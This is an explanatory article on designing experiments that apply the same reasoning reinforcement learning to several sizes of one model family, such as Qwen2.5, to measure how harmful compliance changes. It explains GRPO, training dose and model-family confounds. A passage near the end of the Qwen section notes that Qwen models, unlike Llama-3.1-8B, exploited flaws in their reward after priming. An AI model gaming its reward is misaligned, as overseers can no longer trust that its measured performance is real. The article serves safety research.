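# Training several sizes of one model family with the same reasoning reinforcement learning to study safety behavior

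## What a same-recipe experiment can separate

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size usually means its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Developers often release one design in several sizes. Qwen2.5, an open family from Alibaba's Qwen Team, comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

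Safety researchers want to know whether the large models in a family behave differently from the small ones, how reinforcement learning on reasoning problems affects that behavior, and whether the effect is the same at every size. They can rarely answer these questions by comparing the models companies release, because a large model and a small one usually differ in training as well as in size. A same-recipe experiment takes several sizes of one family, gives each the same reinforcement learning, and measures safety before and after.

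The set of models is a *size ladder*, and each model is a *rung*. The *recipe* is the full specification of a training run: data, reward, algorithm, hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes in advance) and stopping rule. A common safety measure is *harmful compliance*, which means answering a harmful request instead of refusing it, even if the answer is useless (for example, instructions for making a poison that don't work).

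### What each rung has already been through

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the usual estimate of the cost is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the parameter count, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter per token to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The Qwen Team gives 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. If every size saw all of them, the 7-billion-parameter model (7B for short) took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations and the 72B model about 7.8 × 10²⁴.

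Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but has had little practice at following or declining instructions. Further training turns it into an *instruction-tuned* model, which Qwen labels "Instruct". For Qwen2.5, this meant fine-tuning on over a million example responses, then training on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers, then reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Harmlessness was one of the criteria behind those scores. In an experiment that starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct, "before RL" therefore means before the experiment's own RL, since the model has already had reinforcement learning, some of it aimed at safety.

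A *chain of thought* is the working that a model writes out before its final answer, and *reasoning length* is the number of tokens in it. *Reasoning RL* rewards a model for correct final answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Many papers call it RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI. DeepSeek-AI took a base model and, without fine-tuning it first, rewarded only correct answers and a required layout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew steadily longer although the reward did not depend on length.

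The reward did not cover harmful requests either, so any change reasoning RL causes in how often a model complies with them is a side effect. There is no particular reason to expect that effect to be equally large in a 1.5B model and a 32B one.

### One step of GRPO

Most reasoning-RL studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step, the current model first writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem. DeepSeek-AI used 64 answers per problem for DeepSeekMath and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

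Each answer then gets a reward. DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model to assign it. The version now usually used for reasoning RL has a checking program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out this version in full.

The algorithm next compares each answer with its siblings. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

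$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In general, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, a correct answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

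If only one of sixteen answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias in the method, because dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A small model may fail every attempt at a problem that a large one solves half the time. This is one way the same recipe can give two models a different *dose*, meaning how much the recipe actually changes a given model (in steps, compute, reward gained or distance from the starting model).

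Finally the algorithm updates the weights. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes the score

$$s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the update raises the average of these scores, taken first over the tokens within each answer and then over the $G$ answers. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ of that answer, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The update makes tokens from above-average answers more likely and tokens from below-average answers less likely.

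Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a clipping parameter of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ at every model size. With this setting, once the probability of a token in a correct answer has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the training objective.

The last term, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$, penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference is usually the starting checkpoint (the model's saved weights before this training), so the penalty pulls the model back toward its original behavior, including its refusals. But when DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1, it replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying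 the model to its starting point.

Naming GRPO as the algorithm therefore leaves a lot unspecified. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. *PrAg-PO* (2026) gives long answers more weight by averaging over all the tokens in a group, whereas the original formula averages within each answer first. Any of these changes could plausibly affect safety, so a recipe has to state them.

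### Why released models make poor comparisons

The cheap alternative is to download a small model and a large one and compare how often they refuse. Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, illustrates the trouble. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage process for the flagship models, with fine-tuning on long chains of thought, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and then broader fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The smaller models got their abilities largely by distillation, which is training on the outputs of larger models. If a small Qwen3 model refuses less often than a big one, size might be the reason, or the missing reinforcement learning might be, or something the teacher model passed on. (A size ladder whose models all learned reasoning by imitating a stronger model's written solutions is a *distilled ladder*. It is a different object from a ladder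 on which each rung did its own reinforcement learning.)

Comparing a released reasoning model with its base model of the same size does not help much either. To turn its base model into DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it on thousands of example conversations, ran reasoning RL, fine-tuned it again, and ran a second round of RL. That second round included a safety reward from a model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A difference in refusals between the base model and DeepSeek-R1 reflects the whole process, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning RL.

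### The grid

The same-recipe design is a factorial design, meaning that it includes every model size at every training stage. Tan and colleagues built a large one for mathematics, using base and instruction-tuned models at all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, with the same GRPO settings throughout and three repeats of each configuration. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, measured harmfulness in a small one with 7B and 32B models, although their appendix appears to list a different KL coefficient for each size.

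Write $Y$ for the measure, with subscripts $S$ and $L$ for a small and a large model and 0 and 1 for before and after the recipe. The *size effect* is the difference between sizes at the same stage, for instance $Y_{L0}-Y_{S0}$. The *RL effect* is the change from before to after at one size, for instance $Y_{L1}-Y_{L0}$. The *interaction* is the amount by which the RL effect differs between sizes:

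$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{L1}-Y_{L0})-(Y_{S1}-Y_{S0})$$

This is the difference-in-differences formula. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Harmful compliance (invented) | Before RL | After RL | RL effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| 32B model | 8% | 20% | +12 points |
| Size effect (32B minus 1.5B) | −12 points | −6 points | Interaction: +6 points |

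The 32B model is safer than the 1.5B model both before and after training, but the recipe damages it more, and it loses half of its initial lead. A researcher who tested the models only after training would find that the larger one is safer but miss this loss. If they tested only the 1.5B model to save compute, they would measure a 6-point drop in safety from reasoning RL, which is half the drop in the 32B model.

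With released models, people often have to compare a small model without reasoning RL to a large model with it. The figure here is 20% for both, but the zero difference is the sum of a size effect of −12 percentage points, an RL effect on the small model of +6 and an interaction of +6. Someone who saw only these two models would naturally conclude that neither size nor RL had an effect.

A stored model does not change unless someone trains it, so each size's starting checkpoint serves as its control. The second subtraction only shows whether the effect of training depends on size. Economists who use the same formula need an untreated group to estimate the change that would have happened anyway, because the things they study, such as employment in two neighboring states, change by themselves.

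Real cells are noisier than invented ones. Two runs of the same recipe can produce different models because they had different *training seeds*, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. An *evaluation seed* determines the random choices made when sampling answers from a finished model. The interaction is calculated from four measured rates, each with its own error, so it is harder to estimate precisely than either of the simple effects. It also depends on the scale, so an interaction in percentage points need not match one in ratios. Near zero, a *floor effect* can hide a real difference, because a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has almost no room to improve.

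### What the grid leaves open

If the runs share a recipe, the experiment measures the effect of that recipe on that model family at the sizes tested. The comparison before and after RL is well supported because the experimenter applied the recipe and has the checkpoint from just before it. But this comparison measures the effect of the whole recipe, and attributing that effect to the correctness reward in particular would require another run with the same data and number of steps but a different reward.

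The experimenter did not assign model size, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rises together with pretraining compute. By the 6$ND$ estimate, a 72B model trained on the same text as a 0.5B model has had 144 times the pretraining compute. The grid therefore can't be used to separate the effects of parameter count and pretraining compute, which would take models of one size trained on different amounts of text. The models also differ in smaller ways. The 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has only 28, and the Qwen Team used scaling laws to choose pretraining settings, such as the learning rate, to suit each size. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the models share an architecture, so that parameter count is the only variable in their analysis.

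In some families, the sizes are even less comparable. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the generation before Qwen2.5, reports that the 0.5B model was trained on a 12-trillion-token dataset with a looser quality filter, while the other dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) were trained on 7 trillion tokens. A difference between the 0.5B model and the next size up could therefore come from the data rather than from model size.

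Parameters and compute increase together, which hardly matters to someone choosing a model to deploy but does matter for the claim that size itself makes a model safer or less safe. General ability also rises with size, so analysts often add a *capability score*, one number that summarizes a model's results on general, non-safety benchmarks. The grid also leaves out the compute needed to run each model. A small model with a long chain of thought can use as many operations as a large model with a short one, so comparing models at *matched compute*, where both use the same number of operations, can give a different result from comparing them by size.

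The evidence so far on whether results extend beyond the models tested is more encouraging for mathematics than for safety. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to Qwen models from 0.5B to 32B, and it closely predicted the 72B model's learning efficiency. They then repeated the training on Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. A curve of the same form fitted well, but performance levels differed, with the largest Llama model peaking at about 50% on the held-out problems and the largest Qwen model at about 59%.

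All of that concerns mathematics, the skill the recipe rewarded. The larger models' scores fell on logic puzzles, which it did not reward. The reward does not cover harmful compliance either, so the logic puzzle results are probably a better guide than the mathematics results to how harmful compliance might change with an untested recipe, model family or size.

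## Choosing the model family and the starting checkpoint

To fill in such a grid, a researcher first needs a model family whose sizes differ in little besides parameter count. Ideally, the developer has published the weights of several sizes that share one architecture, were pretrained on the same amount of the same text, and then received the same instruction and safety tuning. None of the four families below clearly meets every condition. Unequal instruction and safety tuning matters less to an experiment that starts from base models, which haven't had that tuning.

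The problem is usually with the small models, which a developer may distill from a larger model in the family or make by pruning, instead of training them from scratch. Pruning means deleting part of a larger trained network and training the rest until its performance recovers. With either method, the small model can inherit behaviors from the large one, possibly including its refusals.

### Four candidate families

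Qwen2.5 comes closest for most purposes. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes seven sizes, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, that share a tokenizer and a basic design. It describes one 18-trillion-token dataset but gives no token count for each size, so equal pretraining is a reasonable but unconfirmed assumption. It also describes a single tuning process for the whole family, with no distillation from larger Qwen2.5 models. The models up to 3B use one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, while those from 7B up use two separate matrices and accept longer inputs. The 3B and 72B models have Qwen's own licenses and the other five have Apache 2.0, so anyone who plans to publish trained checkpoints should check the licenses early.

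Qwen3's base models are better documented, but its instruction-tuned models were not all trained the same way. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* covers six dense sizes from 0.6B to 32B. It states that all the models were pretrained in three stages, first on over 30 trillion tokens, then on about 5 trillion tokens richer in science, code and reasoning, and finally on long documents. The 32B then had its own reinforcement learning, while the five smaller dense models were distilled from it or from the 235B flagship. They first imitated the teachers' answers, then wrote their own answers while training pushed their token probabilities toward the teacher's. An experiment on Qwen3 should therefore start from the base models, and anyone who wants to include the 32B should first check that its base weights are available.

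*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 405B model in detail and adds that Meta used "similar recipes" for the 8B and 70B. Similar may be good enough, but this gives only three sizes, spaced far apart. Llama 3.2 later added a 1B model, but its pretraining incorporated the logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that fine-tunes the 1B model. That is distillation during pretraining, so even the base version is unsuitable. The Llama replication by Tan and colleagues ran from 1B to 70B, and its smallest model probably has this flaw.

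OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has intermediate checkpoints that let researchers vary the amount of training text while keeping architecture and parameter count fixed, which a comparison across model sizes cannot do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies RL with random rewards to 37 checkpoints of the 7B model, saved at different points in pretraining and in the mid-training that followed. Pretraining alone covers about 3.9 trillion tokens. A safety researcher could give an early and a late checkpoint the same refusal training and then the same reasoning RL. If the effect of RL differed between them as much as it does between a 7B and a 32B model, pretraining would be a serious alternative to size as the explanation.

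### Two public ladders

Two groups published studies in March 2025 that trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on five sizes from 0.5B to 32B, leaving out the 3B and 72B. It also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, and four models from other families. Each model was trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty). In each round, the model generated eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and the reward depended only on correctness.

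Zeng and colleagues write that they used the same hyperparameters for all the models. Their appendix, though, lists three settings that changed with size.

| Qwen2.5 size | Problems | Prompt | KL coefficient | Average of six math benchmarks (%) | AIME 2024, 32 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | MATH levels 1–4 | Simple | 0.0001 | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| 1.5B | MATH levels 3–5 | Simple | 0.0001 | 18.5 → 36.1 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
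| 7B | MATH levels 3–5 | Chat format | 0.0001 | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| 14B | MATH levels 3–5 | Chat format | 0.0001 | 43.2 → 56.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| 32B | MATH levels 3–5 | Chat format | 0.001 | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Only the 7B and 14B runs match on all three settings, and those models differ in size by just a factor of two. Zeng and colleagues adjusted the settings to suit weaker models. When they gave Mistral-7B the hardest problems, its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and complicated prompts made weak models produce nonsense early in training. Adjusting the settings is a sensible way to get a good model at every size, but it confounds any estimate of the interaction.

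If dose is measured by improvement in mathematics, the ranking of the model sizes depends on which score is used. On the six-benchmark average, the 1.5B model gained most (17.6 points) and the 0.5B least (8.8). But for most of these scores, the base models always produced their most probable token while the trained models sampled at random, so part of the change may come from the decoding method. On AIME 2024, which used the same sampling before and after training, the gain is under half a point at 0.5B and almost 23 points at 32B, although the 14B gained less than the 7B. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

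*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm on which GRPO is based. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. With the paper's settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, which is then normalized across the batch. Unlike in GRPO, a problem on which every answer fails can still change the model, because the critic may have predicted a higher reward.

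Hu and colleagues used about 129,000 problems and sampled 64 answers to each of 128 problems per training step. They also dropped the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, after finding in tests on the 7B model that training was faster and final results were better without it. Final accuracy on MATH-500, a held-out set of 500 MATH problems, was 31.0%, 58.0%, 81.4% and 92.2% from the smallest model to the largest. Their table of results by size has no starting scores, so it shows how accuracy after training varies with size but not how much RL changed each model's accuracy.

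Unlike the other models, the 32B model also trained for 100 extra steps on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. The two projects' final MATH-500 scores are within 4 points of each other at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, but Open-Reasoner-Zero is almost 10 points ahead at 32B. The extra stage and the larger dataset may each explain some of that gap.

Neither project measured harmful compliance, but their trained weights are public, so a safety researcher can evaluate them without repeating the training. It would be wise to check first how much the models changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of the internal activations of four SimpleRL-Zoo models with those of their base models on XSTest, a set of prompts for testing excessive refusal. The average cosine similarity was at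 least 0.9998 (1 means that the activations point in the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. The paper leaves the RL models out of its main analysis because they had barely changed, and it draws no conclusion about RL in general.

One of the four was Qwen2.5-32B, whose AIME score rose sixfold, so a model's behavior can evidently change a lot even when its activations on a prompt stay nearly identical. But if these checkpoints refused exactly as often as their base models, a low dose of training would be the first explanation to consider. Tan and colleagues' 63 runs are a better template for the design because they kept the GRPO settings constant.

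### Base or instruction-tuned

Starting from instruction-tuned models lets researchers test whether reasoning RL erodes existing safety training. They can also start from base models to study what reasoning RL does when there was little safety training to begin with, but if a model rarely refuses before RL, its refusal rate cannot fall much.

A base model's test scores can also understate its general knowledge. Zeng and colleagues report that after training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 63.5% to 79.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Yet the Qwen Team had measured 79.7% for the same base model with five worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning RL probably taught the model to answer in a usable form, since it can hardly have learned law or biology from MATH problems. The size of this problem varies between models. At 7B, the score rose only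 from 38.6% to 47.0%, still far below the Qwen Team's 74.2%.

Results on harmful requests could mislead in the same way. A base model may respond to a request for bomb-making instructions by writing three more questions in the same style, which is neither refusal nor compliance. If the model answers directly after RL, harmful compliance has risen even though the model has not become less inclined to refuse. A study with base models should therefore count responses that neither refuse nor answer as a separate category.

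Zeng and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions and check their own work before any RL, and attribute this to the synthetic text in their pretraining data. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from the previous generation, generated some of that text, so the base models may have picked up a few of its refusals.

Instruction-tuned models answer in a consistent format and already refuse harmful requests, so the study can measure whether reasoning RL weakens those refusals. But their safety tuning may have worked better at some sizes than at others. For example, the Qwen Team ordered the prompts in its own RL by how much the reward model's scores varied between answers, with high-variance prompts first. If it ranked them separately for each size, the 1.5B and 32B models were trained on the harmful requests in a different order. Measuring each size's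 refusal rate before the reasoning RL shows differences in how often the models refuse, but not in how firmly the refusals are established. Two models that both refuse 95% of harmful requests could stop refusing at different speeds.

Fine-tuning a model before RL can also lower the reasoning performance it reaches. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset for varying numbers of steps, then applied the same RL to each version. The best average math score was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 44.6% after 20 steps and 34.4% after 1,000. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and Qwen's own fine-tuning contained far more mathematical reasoning, so the drop for Qwen2.5-Instruct could well be smaller.

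A researcher with enough compute could fine-tune every base model on the same instructions and refusals before starting the RL. The researcher would then know exactly what safety training each model had received, although its effect could still vary with size. For most studies of lost refusals, the released instruction-tuned models seem the better main set, with base-model runs at two sizes as a check. Adding reasoning RL to these models makes it the last stage of training, which is unusual. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 flagships had their reasoning RL before a final round of broader RL. The experiment therefore tests how well existing refusals survive reasoning RL, rather than how often a finished commercial model refuses.

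### Why Qwen2.5 needs a second family beside it

Most of the available evidence comes from Qwen2.5, which responds to RL in some strange ways. The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews along with the replies to it. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

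Clipping is one explanation for why random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on mathematics. Suppose a token already has a probability of 0.9. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit would be 0.72. Random rewards raise and lower the token's probability equally often, but clipping limits only the decreases, so on balance the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

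Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This looks like strong evidence that the MATH-500 scores are inflated, and it fits the weak result on AIME 2025.

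Other researchers object that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and report gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It also rejects the idea that its own training data was contaminated, because none of those datasets appear among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. That is weaker evidence than a reconstruction test, because it depends on the list being complete. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

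Most of this concerns the mathematics-specialized model, but the general models, which a safety researcher would normally use, are unusual too. Zeng and colleagues counted how often answers to olympiad problems included habits such as verifying a result or backtracking from an error. In Mistral-Small-24B, these two habits were almost absent before RL and rose to about half of the answers during it. In Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, they were common at the start and changed little. If RL on Qwen2.5 mostly strengthens existing habits, its effect on refusals may depend on what was in Qwen's pretraining data. Adding more Qwen2.5 sizes would not reveal this dependence, because they all share that data.

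A run with random rewards at each size would show whether any change in refusals requires a meaningful reward. Testing whether the result holds outside Qwen requires a second model family. Qwen3 is a poor choice for this because the Qwen Team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of its pretraining text. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B would be more independent, and *Checking the Checkers* cites one safety-relevant difference: Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting flaws in its reward even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

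The second family will probably need some changes to the recipe. Zeng and colleagues had to give Llama-3.1-8B their easiest problems and a simple prompt, and its average math score still rose only from 10.6% to 22.0%. When they also penalized answers that broke a formatting rule, training collapsed. An experimenter using both families should therefore try the recipe on Llama first, then run the version that works there on Qwen.

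## Keeping the recipe the same across sizes

Even when the starting checkpoints are comparable, using the same problems, learning rate and number of steps for every model size does not give each model the same amount of effective training, because a model's starting ability determines how often it can learn anything from a problem.

### How often a problem gives a learning signal

Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that the current model answers a given problem correctly, and $G$ the number of answers in a group. If the answers are independent, all of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so the problem gives a learning signal with probability

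$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For $G=8$, this probability is about 0.15 at $p=0.02$, 0.99 at $p=0.5$ and 0.34 at $p=0.95$. If a 0.5B model solved a competition problem in 2% of attempts, a 7B model in 50% and a 32B model in 95%, the 7B model would learn from that problem far more often than the other two. Larger groups narrow the gap, as the table shows for group sizes from 4 to 64.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
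|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned too much before RL. At the worst point its pass rate was 2%, and by this formula about 85% of its groups of eight gave no signal. That figure is a lower bound, because the formula applies to one problem at a time and the calculation uses an average pass rate. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has an average pass rate of 50% but gets no signal. An experimenter therefore needs each rung's pass rate on every training problem, or at least on a good sample.

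When a group does contain both right and wrong answers, the size of the update varies less. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives it exactly. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the correct answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ the same for the wrong ones. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the advantages combine (leaving out clipping and the KL penalty) into

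$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

With eight answers, the factor in front is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. It is smaller with one correct answer because only that answer has a large advantage. Averaged over all groups, including those with no signal, the factor is about 0.05 at a pass rate of 0.02 and 0.46 at a pass rate of 0.5, a ninefold difference. The weights may not move nine times less at the lower pass rate, because AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A weak signal can therefore lead to noisier steps rather than smaller ones.

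Raising $G$, the number of answers sampled per problem, at every model size helps but takes more compute per problem. In a side experiment on 7B models, Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers. Groups of 32 gave the best results for a given number of problems, but when compute was held fixed, the best group size depended on the compute budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) also reports that the best number of answers per problem rises with the compute available for sampling, and that easy and hard problems need different allocations of that compute.

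### One recipe on seven sizes

Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiment is the fullest test of a fixed recipe in the Qwen2.5 family. The main grid of sizes, versions and repeats contains 42 of the 63 models, and the rest presumably come from side experiments. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the batch size was 512, the KL coefficient was 0.001, and answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. The training set had over 50,000 problems. The outcome measure, test loss $L$, was the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong.

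They found that loss falls with training compute $C$ according to

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the parameter count and $E(N)$ a constant for each size. The learning efficiency $k(N)$ determines how fast errors fall as compute grows. It approaches $K_{\max}$ in very large models and reaches half of that at $N_0$ parameters. For the base models from 0.5B to 32B, the fit gave $K_{\max}=0.152$ and $N_0=17.4$ billion. With those values, ten times the compute removes about 1% of the errors at 0.5B, 10% at 7B, 20% at 32B and 25% at 72B.

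An alternative curve in their appendix measures the dose more directly by estimating the largest reduction in loss that training could achieve in each base model: 7 percentage points at 3B, 19 at 7B, 25 at 14B, 33 at 32B and 31 at 72B. These are extrapolations from the first 30% of each run, so the exact values are doubtful. Still, if this recipe changed refusals more at 32B than at 3B, the first explanation to consider would be that the 32B model had learned over four times as much.

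Tan and colleagues emphasize that learning efficiency saturates, improving little beyond 32B. But their formula levels off whatever data it is fitted to, and only one size in the family is larger than 32B. The estimates of $N_0$ for Qwen2.5 range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion, depending on the models and the fitting method. The slowdown looks real, but its limit is poorly known.

At equal compute, the 32B model is ahead of the 72B model early in training and falls behind later. Tan and colleagues count compute as $6NT$ for $T$ processed tokens, so a given budget buys the 32B model 2.25 times as many tokens. An experimenter who stopped early would therefore rank the two sizes the wrong way round. (The count covers the weight updates but omits the separate pass that generates the answers, which adds a roughly constant proportion at every size.)

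The order of the problems is also the same for every model size, but it suits some sizes better than others. Tan and colleagues sorted the problems from easy to hard by the pass rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A 0.5B model may therefore soon run out of problems it can solve, while a 72B model may spend the early steps on problems it already gets right every time.

The repeat on Llama 3 used instruction-tuned models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The fitted $K_{\max}$ was between 0.074 and 0.091, compared with 0.128 to 0.148 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models, so the same settings had a weaker effect on Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude from the similar curves that the optimization process, not the model family, governs how RL scales. That conclusion seems too strong, since each size has its own free constant $E(N)$ and there are only four sizes, none between 8B and 70B.

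The training had little effect outside mathematics. Scores on HumanEval (Python programming) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level science) stayed almost flat at every size, while scores on logic puzzles dropped, most clearly at 14B. Each test had only 164 to 200 problems, so changes of a few points would be hard to detect.

### When small models fail to learn

In other studies, a shared recipe did little for the smallest models or made them worse. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 0.5B to 14B to call software tools. The reward was 1 if the model laid out its reasoning in the required format and its call matched the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. Gains on a standard tool-use benchmark were limited at 0.5B and 1.5B and substantial at larger sizes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method works better as models grow,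 but an all-or-nothing reward would produce the same pattern if the small models rarely met both conditions. They tried partial credit only at 7B, where it lowered accuracy, so its effect on the small models is unknown.

A *Technical Report* (2025) from Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect describes training Qwen2.5 models to write Q, a programming language common in finance. The learning rate and the group size of four were the same from 1.5B to 32B. Every size improved except 1.5B, whose pass rates typically fell. The decline may have come from noisy updates based on the few groups with both passing and failing answers, since a lack of signal alone would have left pass rates flat. The models also differed in more than size, because each started from its own best fine-tuned checkpoint.

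In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) separated starting ability from size. They rewarded models only for producing a particular film quote, after fine-tuning some of them on the quote so that the models started with different chances of producing it.

| Model | Unmodified: before → after RL | Fine-tuned on the quote: before → after RL |
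|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

The largest model in the table learned nothing when it never produced the quote by chance, while the smallest reached 92.5% once it had a head start. Reciting a quote is a toy task, but Clay and colleagues found a similar pattern on a single AIME problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% when rewarded only for the final answer, but reached 92.2% when a second model also gave credit for correct intermediate steps.

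Models as small as 1.5B can improve at mathematics with reinforcement learning. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5B models with the same hyperparameters. They report stable improvement over thousands of steps and average scores of 54.5% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks. If the smallest model in a family fails to learn, it makes sense to suspect the problem set, the reward and the length of training before concluding that the model is too small.

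For large models, the training problems may instead be too easy. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports 18 training runs on 4B to 8B web-browsing agents that had already largely mastered their tasks. None credibly improved on the starting model, and moderate to high learning rates made the text-based agent worse. A 32B model trained on problems that are too easy could likewise lose some of its refusals without getting better at mathematics.

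### Five ways to equalize the dose

The experimenter has to decide what to hold equal, and the choice determines what the interaction means.

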